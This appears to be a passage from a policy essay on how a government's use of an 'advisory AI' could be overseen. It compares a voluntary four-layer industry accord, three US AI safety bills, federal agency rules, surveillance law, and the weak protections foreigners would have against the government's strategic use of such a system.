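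- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which hears from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. None of the four layers would apply if the government itself held the advisory AI. The fourth is still a good model for a legislature, because the auditors report to people outside the management they check.

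Three bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would go further, but none had passed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast abilities grow |
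| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act has the widest reach and is the only one with current support from both parties. Its outline, released on 19 November, includes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, whose duties for developers varied with their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its remaining sponsor,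 the Democrat Lori Trahan, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency and shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

None of the three bills, as their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, would limit what the government may ask a model or require the government to keep a log. A company that built the advisory AI for the government might have to pass the tests as its developer. But the commerce secretary, who could block a model, serves at the president's pleasure and would be unlikely to use that power against the president. The bills could also add to the executive's power, since evaluators inside the companies would learn a great deal about the strongest systems. That is a reason to add rules on government use while keeping the evaluators, who might be the first to notice a dangerous model.

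In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI, which require extra checks on systems that affect people's rights or safety. The rules exclude national security systems, and an advisory AI would almost certainly count as one. A president can also rewrite the rules without Congress.

### What foreigners would still lack

The argument in Congress over Section 702 is about Americans whose messages the NSA collects incidentally while targeting foreigners. No proposal with a realistic chance of passing would require a warrant to target the foreigners themselves. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches didn't protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his home in Mexico.

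Some countries do more. In 2020, in a case brought by foreign journalists, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the German intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. Parliament then created a council of judges to approve such surveillance in advance. The United States set up a special court in 2022 to hear complaints from Europeans and some other foreigners, mainly so that companies could keep moving data across the Atlantic. The court never tells the people who complain whether anyone spied on them, and it rests on an executive order, which a president can withdraw.

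These protections guard against surveillance, but the larger danger from an advisory AI is that the government will use it to gain an advantage over other countries. Suppose the government uses 3,000 of its 100,000 questions to find out the worst trade terms Kenya would accept, the cheapest way to make Japan give up a patent, or which members of a foreign cabinet are most open to pressure. These questions would break no American law. Auditors who read the whole log and recognised every abuse would flag the ten questions about the opposition leader but approve the 3,000 as good work, and the legislators who received their report would represent voters who benefited from the answers. A Kenyan minister could not see the log or vote the committee out, and would have no right to put a question to the system in reply.
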